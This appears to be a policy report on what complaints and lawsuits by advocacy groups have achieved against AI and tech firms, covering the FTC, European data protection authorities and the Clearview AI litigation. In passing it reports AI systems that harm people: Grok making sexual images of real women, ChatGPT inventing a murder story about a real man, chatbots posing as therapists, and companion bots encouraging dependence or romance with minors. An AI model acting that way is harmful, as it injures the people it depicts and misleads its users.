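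The FTC never publicly acted on the complaint, so the best explanation for HireVue's decision is bad publicity about a feature it could easily do without. HireVue kept analysing speech, including intonation, which EPIC thought raised similar problems. A complaint may be enough to persuade a company to drop a feature worth a quarter of one per cent, but an AI developer asked to hold back its best model has far more to lose.

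### OpenAI and the request to halt GPT-4

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, filed a complaint asking the FTC to investigate OpenAI, block further commercial releases of GPT-4 and require independent assessment of such products before release. Marc Rotenberg, who had led EPIC and filed its complaint about HireVue, was one of the two people who announced the CAIDP complaint.

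The complaint came closer to addressing catastrophic risk than anything EPIC had filed. In its announcement, CAIDP (2023) warned of "catastrophic outcomes" if people could not keep control of AI systems. Its materials included OpenAI's own system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The card listed dangers ranging from disinformation to nuclear proliferation. A developer that publishes its test results thus gives complainants evidence they could not gather themselves.

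CAIDP's legal argument was weaker than its evidence. It relied heavily on FTC guidance that AI tools should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound". The guidance describes how the FTC is likely to read the law, but ignoring it is not in itself illegal. To stop a release, the FTC would have had to show that OpenAI was deceiving consumers or was likely to cause them substantial injury. The agency has strong remedies once it proves such a case or obtains a settlement. CAIDP cited two settlements, from 2021 and 2022, that required companies to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data.

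In July 2023, less than four months after the complaint, newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. CAIDP called this "the investigation CAIDP requested" and argued that the FTC's questions closely followed its complaint. The questions and the complaint do overlap, but mostly in general terms. The FTC's demand for documents, which the *Washington Post* published, dealt at length with false statements that ChatGPT made about real people and with a security failure in March 2023 that had exposed some users' data. The press had already covered both widely, and Italy's privacy regulator had temporarily blocked ChatGPT after the complaint, so the FTC might have opened the inquiry without CAIDP.

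CAIDP told the agency at one point that "we have not even received an acknowledgement", and asked whether there was an investigation and, if not, why. EPIC had at least received a letter from an FTC official about its complaint on Buzz. In November 2023 CAIDP filed another 37 pages, still asking for an order. The agency did not issue one, so the complaint failed in its main demand, and OpenAI went on to release more capable models.

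CAIDP had also planned to petition the FTC for new rules on generative AI. Such a petition has one advantage over a complaint, because the FTC has had to respond to petitions for rules since its procedures changed in 2021, though it can still refuse them.

EPIC filed its own complaint about OpenAI in October 2024. By the following September the FTC had announced no case in response.

### Companions, therapists and advertising

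Complaints in 2025 focused on people who form attachments to chatbots. In January the Tech Justice Law Project and two youth-focused groups, Encode and the Young People's Alliance, complained to the FTC about Replika, an AI companion service. They accused its maker, Luka, of deceptive advertising and of designing the product to make users emotionally dependent. In June the Consumer Federation of America's coalition filed its complaint about therapist bots on Character.AI and Meta AI Studio.

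In September the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested the bots for harm to children and teenagers, how they made money from users' engagement and what they told parents. The orders were part of a broad study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act and did not require any company to change a product.

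The first complaint seems unlikely to have prompted the FTC's orders, since Luka did not receive one. The therapist complaint is a more likely cause because the orders covered both services it named, but the coalition had complained about false claims to professional qualifications, and the FTC was mainly concerned with children. The orders also had a more recent cause. In August Reuters had revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and within two weeks 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about the danger to minors.

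The therapist complaint probably had more influence in Texas. On 18 August 2025, two months after the coalition wrote to every state attorney general, Ken Paxton of Texas announced an investigation into Meta AI Studio and Character.AI for deceptively presenting themselves as mental health tools. Paxton named the same two services as the complaint, raised the same legal issue, and made the same point about false promises of confidentiality. This close, specific match is good evidence of influence, even though Texas had been investigating Character.AI over children's privacy since December 2024. It also suggests that the coalition was sensible to write to so many offices.

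The coalition had wanted Character.AI to bar bots that posed as therapists. In October 2025 the company instead announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it faced questions from the FTC and lawsuits from the families of several young users. The new rule matched those concerns better than the coalition's.

On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the advertisements they saw. A coalition of privacy and consumer groups asked the FTC to intervene before the change took effect. The groups had an advantage that most complainants lack, since Meta was already under an FTC order and had given ten weeks' notice. The FTC did not intervene, and Meta went ahead on schedule. After *EPIC v. FTC*, the groups could not ask a court to make the agency decide in time.

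### Grok's sexual images

The Consumer Federation of America also gave officials an early warning about Grok. In August 2025 Grok's developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, released an image and short-video generator with a "Spicy" setting. Journalists soon found that it would produce nude videos of celebrities. That month, the Federation and other groups wrote to the FTC and the state attorneys general, asking for an investigation and warning of sexual images of people who had not consented.

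No public investigation followed. Around the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs other people had posted, and it often did. On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation on its site to paying subscribers. On 14 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Two days later Bonta ordered xAI to stop producing such images.

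The Federation correctly warned of the danger five months early, but there is little sign that its letter caused what happened in January. Bonta's announcement cited an "avalanche of reports" in recent weeks. Before he acted, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British media regulator had opened an investigation, though officials there had never received the letter. The letter may have helped in less visible ways, for example by giving lawyers in some attorney general's office a ready analysis of the law. But officials around the world acted once the images had spread widely, and X had restricted the tool before any American authority announced an investigation.

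The case is a bad sign for how authorities will respond to warnings about more serious dangers. They waited to act until many people had been hurt, even though the product was public, anyone could repeat the journalists' tests, and the likely harm was easy to understand.

### New leadership at the FTC

How the FTC treats a complaint depends a good deal on who runs the agency. Its commissioners approved the 2011 settlements with Google and Facebook unanimously. In 2019 they approved settlements with YouTube and Facebook by three votes to two, with the two Democrats, Slaughter and Rohit Chopra, opposed. CAIDP addressed its 2023 letters to Lina Khan, a chair who had often spoken about the risks of AI.

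Andrew Ferguson replaced Khan in January 2025. In March President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners, including Slaughter, so complainants lost the members most likely to press for tougher terms or publish a dissent. In July the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders for any that burdened AI innovation. That December the agency cancelled a 2024 consent order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake product reviews. FTC orders evidently last twenty years at most, and a later commission can end one much sooner.

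The FTC's new leadership remained interested in some kinds of AI complaint. Under Ferguson, the agency issued the September 2025 orders on companion chatbots and kept protecting children as a stated priority. A group that reported a chatbot's effect on teenagers therefore had a reasonable chance of being heard, while a group that wanted the FTC to delay a powerful model would have been requesting something the White House had told the agency to avoid. State attorneys general became more important as a result, as the therapist and Grok cases show.

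The table shows the number of months from each complaint to the first known official act on its subject, whether or not the complaint caused it. For Facebook and Buzz, that act is the settlement announcement, because the dates the investigations opened are not public.

| Complaint | Months to first official act | Product change | Evidence that the complaint caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook privacy settings (EPIC and others, 2009) | 23 | Consent required for future changes; old settings not restored | Moderate |
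| Google Buzz (EPIC, 2010) | 13 | Main redesign came before the complaint; the order added consent and audits | None for the redesign, moderate for the order |
| YouTube (Center for Digital Democracy and others, 2018) | Less than 1 | No personalised advertisements on children's videos | Strong |
| HireVue (EPIC, 2019) | None known | Face analysis dropped, speech analysis kept | Weak to moderate |
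| OpenAI (CAIDP, 2023) | 4 | No halt to releases | Weak for the inquiry |
| OpenAI (EPIC, 2024) | None known | None known | None |
| Replika (Tech Justice Law Project and others, 2025) | None known | None known | None |
| Therapist chatbots (Consumer Federation of America and others, 2025) | 2 | Character.AI restricted minors, which the coalition had not asked for | Moderate for the Texas inquiry, weak for the product |
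| Grok's sexual images (Consumer Federation of America and others, 2025) | 5 | Limits on editing pictures of real people | Weak |
| Meta's use of chatbot conversations (coalition letter, 2025) | None known | None; Meta went ahead | None |

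## What have data protection complaints changed in Europe?

EPIC could not make the FTC enforce its order against Google, because American law left that choice to the agency. In Europe, a complainant can take a privacy regulator to court for failing to act. noyb, the Vienna group that complained about Grok, bases its work on that right. By late October 2026, noyb counted 890 cases, 408 of them still open. Regulators have imposed very large fines in response to some of its complaints, but most of the money is still unpaid, and none of the fines noyb lists concerns generative AI.

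### The right to a decision

Under Article 77 of the GDPR, people can complain to the data protection authority where they live, where they work or where they think the breach took place. Someone in Vienna can complain in German to the Austrian authority about a company in Dublin or San Francisco. Article 78 lets the complainant go to court to challenge the authority's decision or its failure to respond. Article 80 lets a nonprofit that works in the public interest and is active in data protection use these rights on the person's behalf, so an advocacy group can act without having been harmed itself. Countries may also choose to let these nonprofits complain without representing anyone.

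Complaints and lawsuits have pushed reluctant authorities to act. In 2019 noyb complained that Spotify did not give users all the data it held on them. noyb then went to court over the Swedish authority's inaction, and in June 2023 the authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million. Austria's authority had tried to limit each person to two complaints a month. noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025) reports that the EU's Court of Justice rejected that limit in January 2025 and held that people can complain as often as they like unless they abuse the right.

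A complainant cannot insist on a penalty. In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on a complaint from the German state of Hesse, where a savings bank employee had looked up a customer's data without permission. The bank had disciplined the employee, and the state's authority took no further action. The Court held that an authority that finds a breach does not have to fine the company or use any other corrective power if the breach can be put right without doing so. National procedures can further weaken complainants' rights. According to noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023), the French and Swedish authorities did not regard complainants as parties to their own cases, and the Polish authority made them travel to Warsaw to photograph the file.

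### One lead authority for most of the industry

A complainant can file with their own country's data protection authority, but another country's authority may decide the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority where a company has its main EU establishment leads its cross-border cases. That authority investigates and drafts a decision, so the company deals with one regulator instead of thirty. The other authorities concerned can object to the draft, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles any dispute with a binding ruling. Because Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and many other American companies run their European business from Ireland, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is usually the lead authority.

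noyb's first complaints show how much this matters. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, it accused Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp of forcing users to accept new terms. France's authority could decide the Google complaint itself, because Google's Irish office did not yet control the use of data in question. It fined Google €50 million in 2019.

The complaints about Facebook and Instagram, which noyb had filed for an Austrian and a Belgian user, went to Ireland's DPC. The DPC accepted Meta's argument that it did not need users' consent for personalised advertising because the advertising was part of its contract with them. Other authorities objected, and the EDPB overruled the DPC in December 2022. The next month the DPC fined Meta a total of €395 million over Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Similar complaints from noyb took about a year in France and four and a half years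 in Ireland, though the comparison is rough because the services differed.

These complaints helped change the product. Meta first tried another legal ground for its advertising. After further rulings against it, Meta began in November 2023 to ask European users either to accept personalised advertising or to pay for a version without advertisements. noyb thought this was not a free choice either, and complained again.

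Part of the original dispute lasted even longer. PPC Land (2026), a news site on advertising and privacy, reports that in January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC for refusing to investigate how Meta handled sensitive data, an issue noyb had raised on that first day in 2018.

### How often does a complaint succeed?

In *Data Protection Day* (2025), noyb calculates from official statistics that 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. National rates ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia, with Ireland at 0.26%.

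The figure is accurate, but it includes investigations that regulators opened without a complaint, so it does not measure how often a complaint leads to a fine. Austria's numbers for 2023 allow a rough correction. Its authority reported 4,030 proceedings and 55 fines, a rate of 1.4%. Of those proceedings, 765 were the authority's own investigations and 876 were cross-border complaints, many of which another country's authority would decide. Even if all 55 fines came from the remaining 2,389 complaints, which were purely national, the rate would be only 2.3%.

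| Authority and year | Cases | Outcome counted | Outcomes per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All European authorities, 2022 | 140,106 complaints and own-initiative cases | 1,819 fines | 1.3 |
| Austria, 2023 | 4,030 complaints and own-initiative cases | 55 fines | 1.4 |
| Spain, 2022 | 15,128 complaints | 378 fines | 2.5 |
| Spain, 2022 | 15,128 complaints | 774 decisions using a corrective power | 5.1 |
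| Hesse, 2024 | 3,839 complaints | 115 corrective measures | 3.0 |
| Portugal, 2025 | 3,201 cases | 2 fines | 0.1 |

None of these ratios tracks the same complaints from filing to outcome. A fine may concern a breach reported four years earlier, and a single fine may cover hundreds of complaints. The denominators also include complaints about legal conduct. This weakens noyb's comparison between Spain's 378 privacy fines and the 3.7 million speeding tickets the country issued in the same year, because speed cameras photograph only drivers who are speeding.

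Spain's rate doubles when the count includes remedies other than fines. The GDPR lets an authority reprimand a company, order it to answer a request or change a practice, make it delete data, or ban a use of data. Fines go to the state, so such an order may be more useful to a person who wants a copy of their file or an advocacy group that wants a product changed. The EDPB (2023) reported that German authorities used corrective powers in 3,261 decisions in 2022, well above the number of fines in all of Europe that year.

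Fines have one advantage over private settlements, which is that other companies notice them. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67% said that a fine on their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 62% said that fines on other organisations would influence their company. noyb has an interest in that result, but it is plausible, since a company can't learn from a competitor's settlement if it never hears about it.

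The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, calculated in 2023 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had closed 83% of its cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution". Irish law treats a settled complaint as withdrawn, so the DPC makes no finding that other users could rely on.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) defends its approach mainly by pointing to changes it obtained without a penalty. Part of its September 2026 review of five years of AI supervision covers the benefits of dealing with companies directly. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) gives its best recent example, a promise by several companies not to train models on private messages. The DPC obtained this promise after weeks of talks, whereas a complaint would probably have taken years. But the DPC did not name the companies or publish their commitments, so advocacy groups cannot check whether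 they keep them. Some companies also promised not to train on health data and other sensitive information, and the DPC was still negotiating with the rest.

Official figures on speed need similar care. The EDPB reported that authorities took an average of two months to close a complaint in Spain and five and a half in Ireland. These averages cover only closed complaints, so a case left untouched for six years does not raise them. In 2023, by contrast, authorities had not decided 86% of noyb's more than 800 cases, and over 58% had been waiting for more than eighteen months. Only 3.9% had ended in a legal finding. noyb brings harder cases than most people do, often against companies with large legal teams, so its record is a good guide to complaints that might change an AI product but not to ordinary ones.

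The authorities blame a lack of money, and the vast majority told the EDPB that their resources were insufficient. The Portuguese authority issued two fines in 2025, totalling €47,000. noyb replies that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. More staff would probably reduce the backlog of complaints, but the Dutch case suggests that authorities must also be willing to impose penalties.

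### Large fines and small payments

noyb's successes are few but very large. It traces €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in GDPR fines from 2018 to 2023 to its own litigation, almost 40% of the total. About 94% of that sum comes from Meta, through the €395 million in January 2023 and a €1.2 billion fine in May of that year.

The larger fine concerned Meta's transfers of European data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. Max Schrems, who later founded noyb, first complained about the transfers in 2013. The dispute reached the Court of Justice twice, and in 2015 and 2020 the court struck down the agreements that allowed such transfers. By noyb's account, Schrems had to litigate against the DPC three times, at an estimated cost of more than €10 million. The DPC eventually issued the fine in an inquiry it had formally opened itself, but the fine clearly resulted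 from Schrems's complaint.

The DPC also ordered Meta to stop the transfers. Two months later, before the order's deadline, the European Commission approved a new agreement with the United States, and the transfers continued. The complaint changed the law on international data transfers twice and produced a record fine, but it did not make Meta keep European data in Europe.

Meta has not had to pay quickly, either, because Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies usually appeal. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the DPC had levied about €4.5 billion in fines by September 2026 and collected barely €20 million. Courts can also annul fines. In 2021 Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million over targeted advertising, after the French group La Quadrature du Net complained on behalf of about 10,000 people. A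 Luxembourg court annulled the fine in March 2026. It largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the authority had not properly assessed Amazon's fault or whether the fine was proportionate, and sent the case back.

Some decisions have changed products more directly. In September 2025, after a complaint from noyb, France's data protection authority fined Google €325 million for placing advertisements that looked like emails in Gmail inboxes. It gave Google six months to stop showing them without consent or pay €100,000 for each day of delay. The authority acted under the EU's separate rules on electronic marketing, which have no one-stop-shop, so the case did not have to go through Ireland.

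Complaints also contribute to cases that are counted in the statistics as the regulator's own. The Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million in September 2026 over its use of location data, after an own-initiative investigation. Yet The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) links the decision to complaints from as early as 2018, eight years before the fine. Google had already changed several of its practices by the time it was fined.

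### Meta's pause

In spring 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would train AI models on their public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Users could object by filling in a form. On 6 June noyb complained to authorities in eleven countries. It wanted Meta to ask for consent first, and it urged the authorities to use an emergency procedure that lets them act in their own countries without waiting for the lead authority. On 14 June Meta agreed to pause the plan.

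The complaints probably helped, given the timing of the pause and its match with noyb's demand. They gave eleven authorities a reason to press the DPC just before a deadline. But the DPC was already in talks with Meta, and it credited the pause to those talks. Meta also paused in the United Kingdom, which noyb's complaints did not cover, at the British regulator's request. The DPC might well have obtained a delay without the complaints, though perhaps a shorter or later one.

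The pause lasted almost a year. In December 2024 the EDPB issued the opinion on AI models that the DPC had requested during the Grok dispute. The opinion accepted that developers could in principle rely on legitimate interest, rather than consent, to train on personal data if they passed the usual tests. Meta resumed training in May 2025. By then, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), it had added clearer notices, an easier way to object, steps to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on what the models produced. noyb did not get its main demand, because users still had to opt out.

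The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German consumer group, made a last attempt to stop the training by asking the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency injunction. The court refused on 23 May 2025, days before the training began. After a provisional review, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest. They gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. They also noted that the DPC had chosen not to intervene. The DPC's year of negotiation had improved Meta's plan, which made it easier to defend in court.

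This is one of the clearest cases of a regulator delaying an AI developer's plans after a civil society complaint. But the delay was narrow, because Meta left out the European posts and went on building models with other data. An authority enforcing the GDPR can keep personal data out of a model, but it has much less control over whether a company builds the model.

### False statements by ChatGPT

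noyb has also tried to use the GDPR against what a model produces. The law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to correct mistakes when people ask. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it could block certain answers but could not correct the underlying error.

In March 2025 noyb took a more serious case to the Norwegian authority. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It produced a story in which he had murdered two of his children, mixed with correct details about his family and home town. Later versions searched the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model.

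The legal argument is strong because accuracy is one of the GDPR's basic principles and the errors were easy to show. Correcting them is harder, because a developer cannot look up and edit one fact in a language model as it could in a database. The GDPR's one-stop-shop system also complicated enforcement. The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI had recently set up its European base. noyb filed the second against OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office did not make the decisions about the product. noyb's list of fines, which runs to the end of October 2026, includes none against OpenAI. Even a successful complaint would have limited effect, because the accuracy rule applies only to what a model produces about identifiable people.

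### Why a court annulled OpenAI's fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster than any of the authorities that received noyb's complaints. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users opt out of training and introduced age checks, and the Garante lifted the ban. According to the Garante's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority opened the case on its own initiative after press reports about the bug, not in response to a complaint.

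The case continued for another year and a half. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had begun training its models without first identifying a legal basis, had not reported the March breach and had not checked users' ages.

In March 2026 Rome's ordinary court annulled the whole decision because the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, no longer had the authority to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. The Garante began formal proceedings in January 2024. On 15 February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment, which made the DPC the lead authority. Under a 2019 opinion of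 the European Data Protection Board, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires a main establishment in the EU. Competence can change until an authority issues a final decision, and the Garante issued its decision nine months after the DPC became the lead.

The Garante had argued that the opinion covered only ongoing breaches. It had sent Ireland evidence of those and kept the case on breaches it considered finished. Judge Damiana Colla rejected the distinction. The opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing breaches, and she read that word as allowing for finished ones too. She also thought the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the breaches in detail before it could decide who was allowed to punish them. Because this point settled the case, she did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections, and the ruling does not decide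 whether OpenAI broke the GDPR.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the judgment, argues that the ruling may have left no authority able to act against OpenAI's early conduct. Ireland's powers come from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the completed breaches took place. The commentary gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that has no EU base and faces about a dozen European investigations. If DeepSeek opened an EU office a month before the first fine, every pending case could fail. The danger may be smaller than the commentary suggests, because the EDPB opinion provides for a pending case to continue before the new lead authority, which makes little sense if that authority can't decide it. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the point.

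The Cross-Border Data Forum's article on the annulment, "One Fine, Zero Survivors", limits the claim in its title to ChatGPT's launch period, and the claim is true only of that period. The Garante has since fined another generative AI company. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million over the companion chatbot Replika, which runs on a large language model. Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc*, an entry in a database of GDPR penalties, records no appeal or annulment. According to the EDPB's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*, the Garante also ordered Luka to bring its use of data into line with the GDPR. It left the question that matters most to other developers, whether the system's training was lawful, to a separate investigation.

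The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, first blocked the Replika chatbot in February 2023 after press reports and its own tests, so this was not a victory for complainants either. In both Italian cases, the regulator used its emergency powers within days or weeks of news reports, without waiting for an advocacy group to prepare a complaint.

### The workers behind the models

On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints about Scale AI, an American company whose Outlier platform pays freelancers to write prompts and rate chatbots' answers. The platform has more than 900,000 workers, and Scale AI's customers include Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). noyb represents one worker in each complaint, according to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026).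 It alleges that tracking tools passed details of the workers' work to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, that the workers had to scan their faces repeatedly, and that Scale AI did not answer their requests for their own data. Scale AI called the claims unfounded and said its workers had consented to practices it had disclosed.

The complainants have an advantage over those in noyb's earlier cases because they worked on training AI and could see parts of the process that ordinary users never see. It should also be easy to verify that answers to their requests are missing. Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so noyb could complain separately in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, and each authority can reach its own decision. But if Scale AI opened a European headquarters before the authorities finished, it could use the Rome judgment to argue that all the cases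 should move to that country's authority.

Complaints about training data may soon become harder to win. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to make clear that AI training can count as a legitimate interest. The member states backed changes that favour AI companies in October 2026, despite noyb's protests, while members of the European Parliament were proposing amendments. If the change becomes law, groups will find it much harder to argue that a developer needs consent to train on people's posts. They could still complain when a company ignores an objection or refuses to hand over someone's data.

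## When does a lawsuit achieve more than a complaint?

Clearview AI, based in New York, copies photographs from public websites, measures the faces in them and sells a search engine that can identify a stranger from one picture. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued it in Illinois. A year later noyb, Privacy International and others complained to European regulators. European authorities have since fined Clearview roughly €100 million, and it has apparently paid nothing. The ACLU's suit won no damages, but it led to a court order that bars Clearview from giving private customers access to its database, and Clearview appears to have obeyed it.

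### What a lawsuit adds and what it costs

The FTC can leave a complaint unanswered, but a judge has to rule on the motions the parties file. Later plaintiffs can cite the ruling, even if the first case settles.

A suit can also expose a company's records through discovery, the stage before an American trial in which each side hands over documents and answers questions under oath. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI over its move away from nonprofit status went to trial in spring 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read his diary to the jury. Less than a month later, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, and the complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), quoted the diary on whether to "just flip to a for-profit".

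A lawsuit can also put much more money at stake, because many laws set a sum for each violation. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica affair, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case* (2026). The jury had found 43.9 million violations, which at $5,000 each came to $219.5 billion before the judge reduced the total. The reduced sum is still five times what the FTC obtained for the whole country in 2019, although New Mexico has only about two million people. The sum therefore depends on how a court counts violations as well as on how many people they affected.

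Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and they need an injured plaintiff who can bear the scrutiny. Discovery lets the defendant demand information from the plaintiff too. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had asked them for a list of everyone who attended his memorial. Most suits settle before trial, often on confidential terms, so the public may never see the documents the plaintiff obtained.

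### The ACLU's case against Clearview

Illinois has an unusually strong biometric data law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which bars private companies from collecting a scan of someone's face without telling them and getting their written consent. The law contains a private right of action, as EPIC's *Clearview AI Banned From Selling Facial Recognition Database Access to Companies* (2022) notes, and the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue over a violation without showing further harm. The ACLU sued Clearview AI in state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. Its fellow plaintiffs included groups that work with sex workers and survivors of sexual assault, who have particular reason to fear that a stranger could identify them.

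The court denied Clearview's request to dismiss the case in August 2021, and the two sides settled the following May, with Clearview admitting no fault. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving private companies and individuals access to its database, with narrow exceptions that the Illinois law allows. It also agreed to deny access to Illinois police and other state and local agencies in Illinois for five years, to let Illinois residents opt out of its search results, and to pay $250,000 in legal fees.

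An earlier lawsuit, rather than the ACLU's, probably led Clearview to stop selling access to private customers. The ACLU's settlement mentions a time before Clearview "ceased providing or selling access" to them, so those sales had already stopped by the time of the settlement. BuzzFeed News reported in early May 2020, three weeks before the ACLU sued, that Clearview had told a federal court it was closing all its private accounts. Clearview said this while defending the earlier suit, which was brought under the same Illinois law.

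The ACLU's lawsuit made Clearview's halt on sales to shops and banks permanent and enforceable. Without the court order, Clearview could have resumed those sales once the publicity faded. If Clearview breaks the agreement, the groups that sued can return to the same judge, and Clearview gave up the right to argue that they lack standing. EPIC could not go to court to enforce the FTC's order against Google.

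The groups made concessions in return. They promised not to sue Clearview again over the same practices. Clearview had to delete its old face measurements but could recreate them from the photographs for its government work. Federal agencies and police outside Illinois could remain customers, so Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business* predicted that the company would carry on much as before. It did, and Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, describes the Bureau of Indian Affairs using the software this year.

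### Fines that Clearview ignored

noyb and its allies complained about Clearview on 27 May 2021 in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom, as Fortune (2021) reported. On paper, the complaints were very successful. Four of the five authorities imposed fines, and the Austrian one found Clearview's conduct unlawful. The Dutch authority added the largest fine of all in 2024.

| Case | Result | Did Clearview pay or comply? |
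|---|---|---|
| ACLU suit, Illinois | Ban on private customers, $250,000 in fees (2022) | Only government customers and their contractors since |
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | No sign of payment |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | No sign of payment |
| France | €20 million (2022), then €5.2 million for disobedience (2023) | No payment by May 2023, and no proof of compliance |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million and four orders (2024) | Regulator did not expect payment |
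| United Kingdom | £7.5 million and a deletion order (2022) | Still under appeal in October 2026 |
| US class action | 23% stake in Clearview, approval cancelled in 2026 | Class members have received nothing |

France's authority gave Clearview two months to stop collecting French residents' data without a legal basis and to delete what it had. EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) records that the company sent no proof of doing either. A spokesperson confirmed that the company had not paid, according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Privacy watchdog fines Clearview again for failing to comply with privacy orders*. The Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) explains that the Dutch authority's orders would have required Clearview to stop its existing operations in the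 EU. Yet the authority told reporters that it did not expect Clearview to pay its fine, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported.

Clearview fought back in court only in Britain. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because it thought the regulator had no jurisdiction over a foreign company serving foreign police. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025, and Clearview then got permission to appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the Court of Appeal scheduled three days of argument on jurisdiction for October 2026, more than four years after the fine.

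In October 2025 noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to bring criminal charges against Clearview and its managers, who could then face arrest if they travelled to Europe. By then Clearview claimed to have more than 60 billion photographs, compared with about 10 billion faceprints when it settled with the ACLU, so neither the complaints nor the lawsuit had stopped the collection.

This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of lawsuits. Clearview has its headquarters in the United States, where a judge can punish it for disobedience, and it says it does not operate in the EU. European plaintiffs who won damages would also have struggled to collect them. The ACLU's settlement was easier to accept because it let Clearview keep its government customers. Clearview argues that the British deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition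 as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). A company has much more reason to resist an order like that, whether it comes from a court or a regulator.

### When the damages exceed the company

Other plaintiffs sued Clearview for money. After the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, people across the country filed class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A panel of judges combined eleven of the cases in Chicago. Clearview had collected so many faces that the possible damages were far more than the small start-up could pay, so the lawyers negotiated a 23% stake in the company for the class instead.

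Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, describes how this deal failed. None of the eight original class representatives would agree to it, so the lead lawyers found four new ones. The deal placed no new limits on Clearview's business. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* explains that the advocacy group objected on behalf of two class members, arguing that the deal would make victims endorse the activity they were suing over. A trial judge approved the deal anyway in March 2025.

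The appeals court cancelled that approval in July 2026, but on narrower grounds. It accepted that a settlement could consist of shares and contain no injunction. It objected that Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one, although nobody from the last group had agreed to the split. Six years after the first suits, the class has no money and no order against Clearview, while the ACLU, which asked only for a change in conduct, got that change in two years.

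### Facebook's housing, job and credit advertisements

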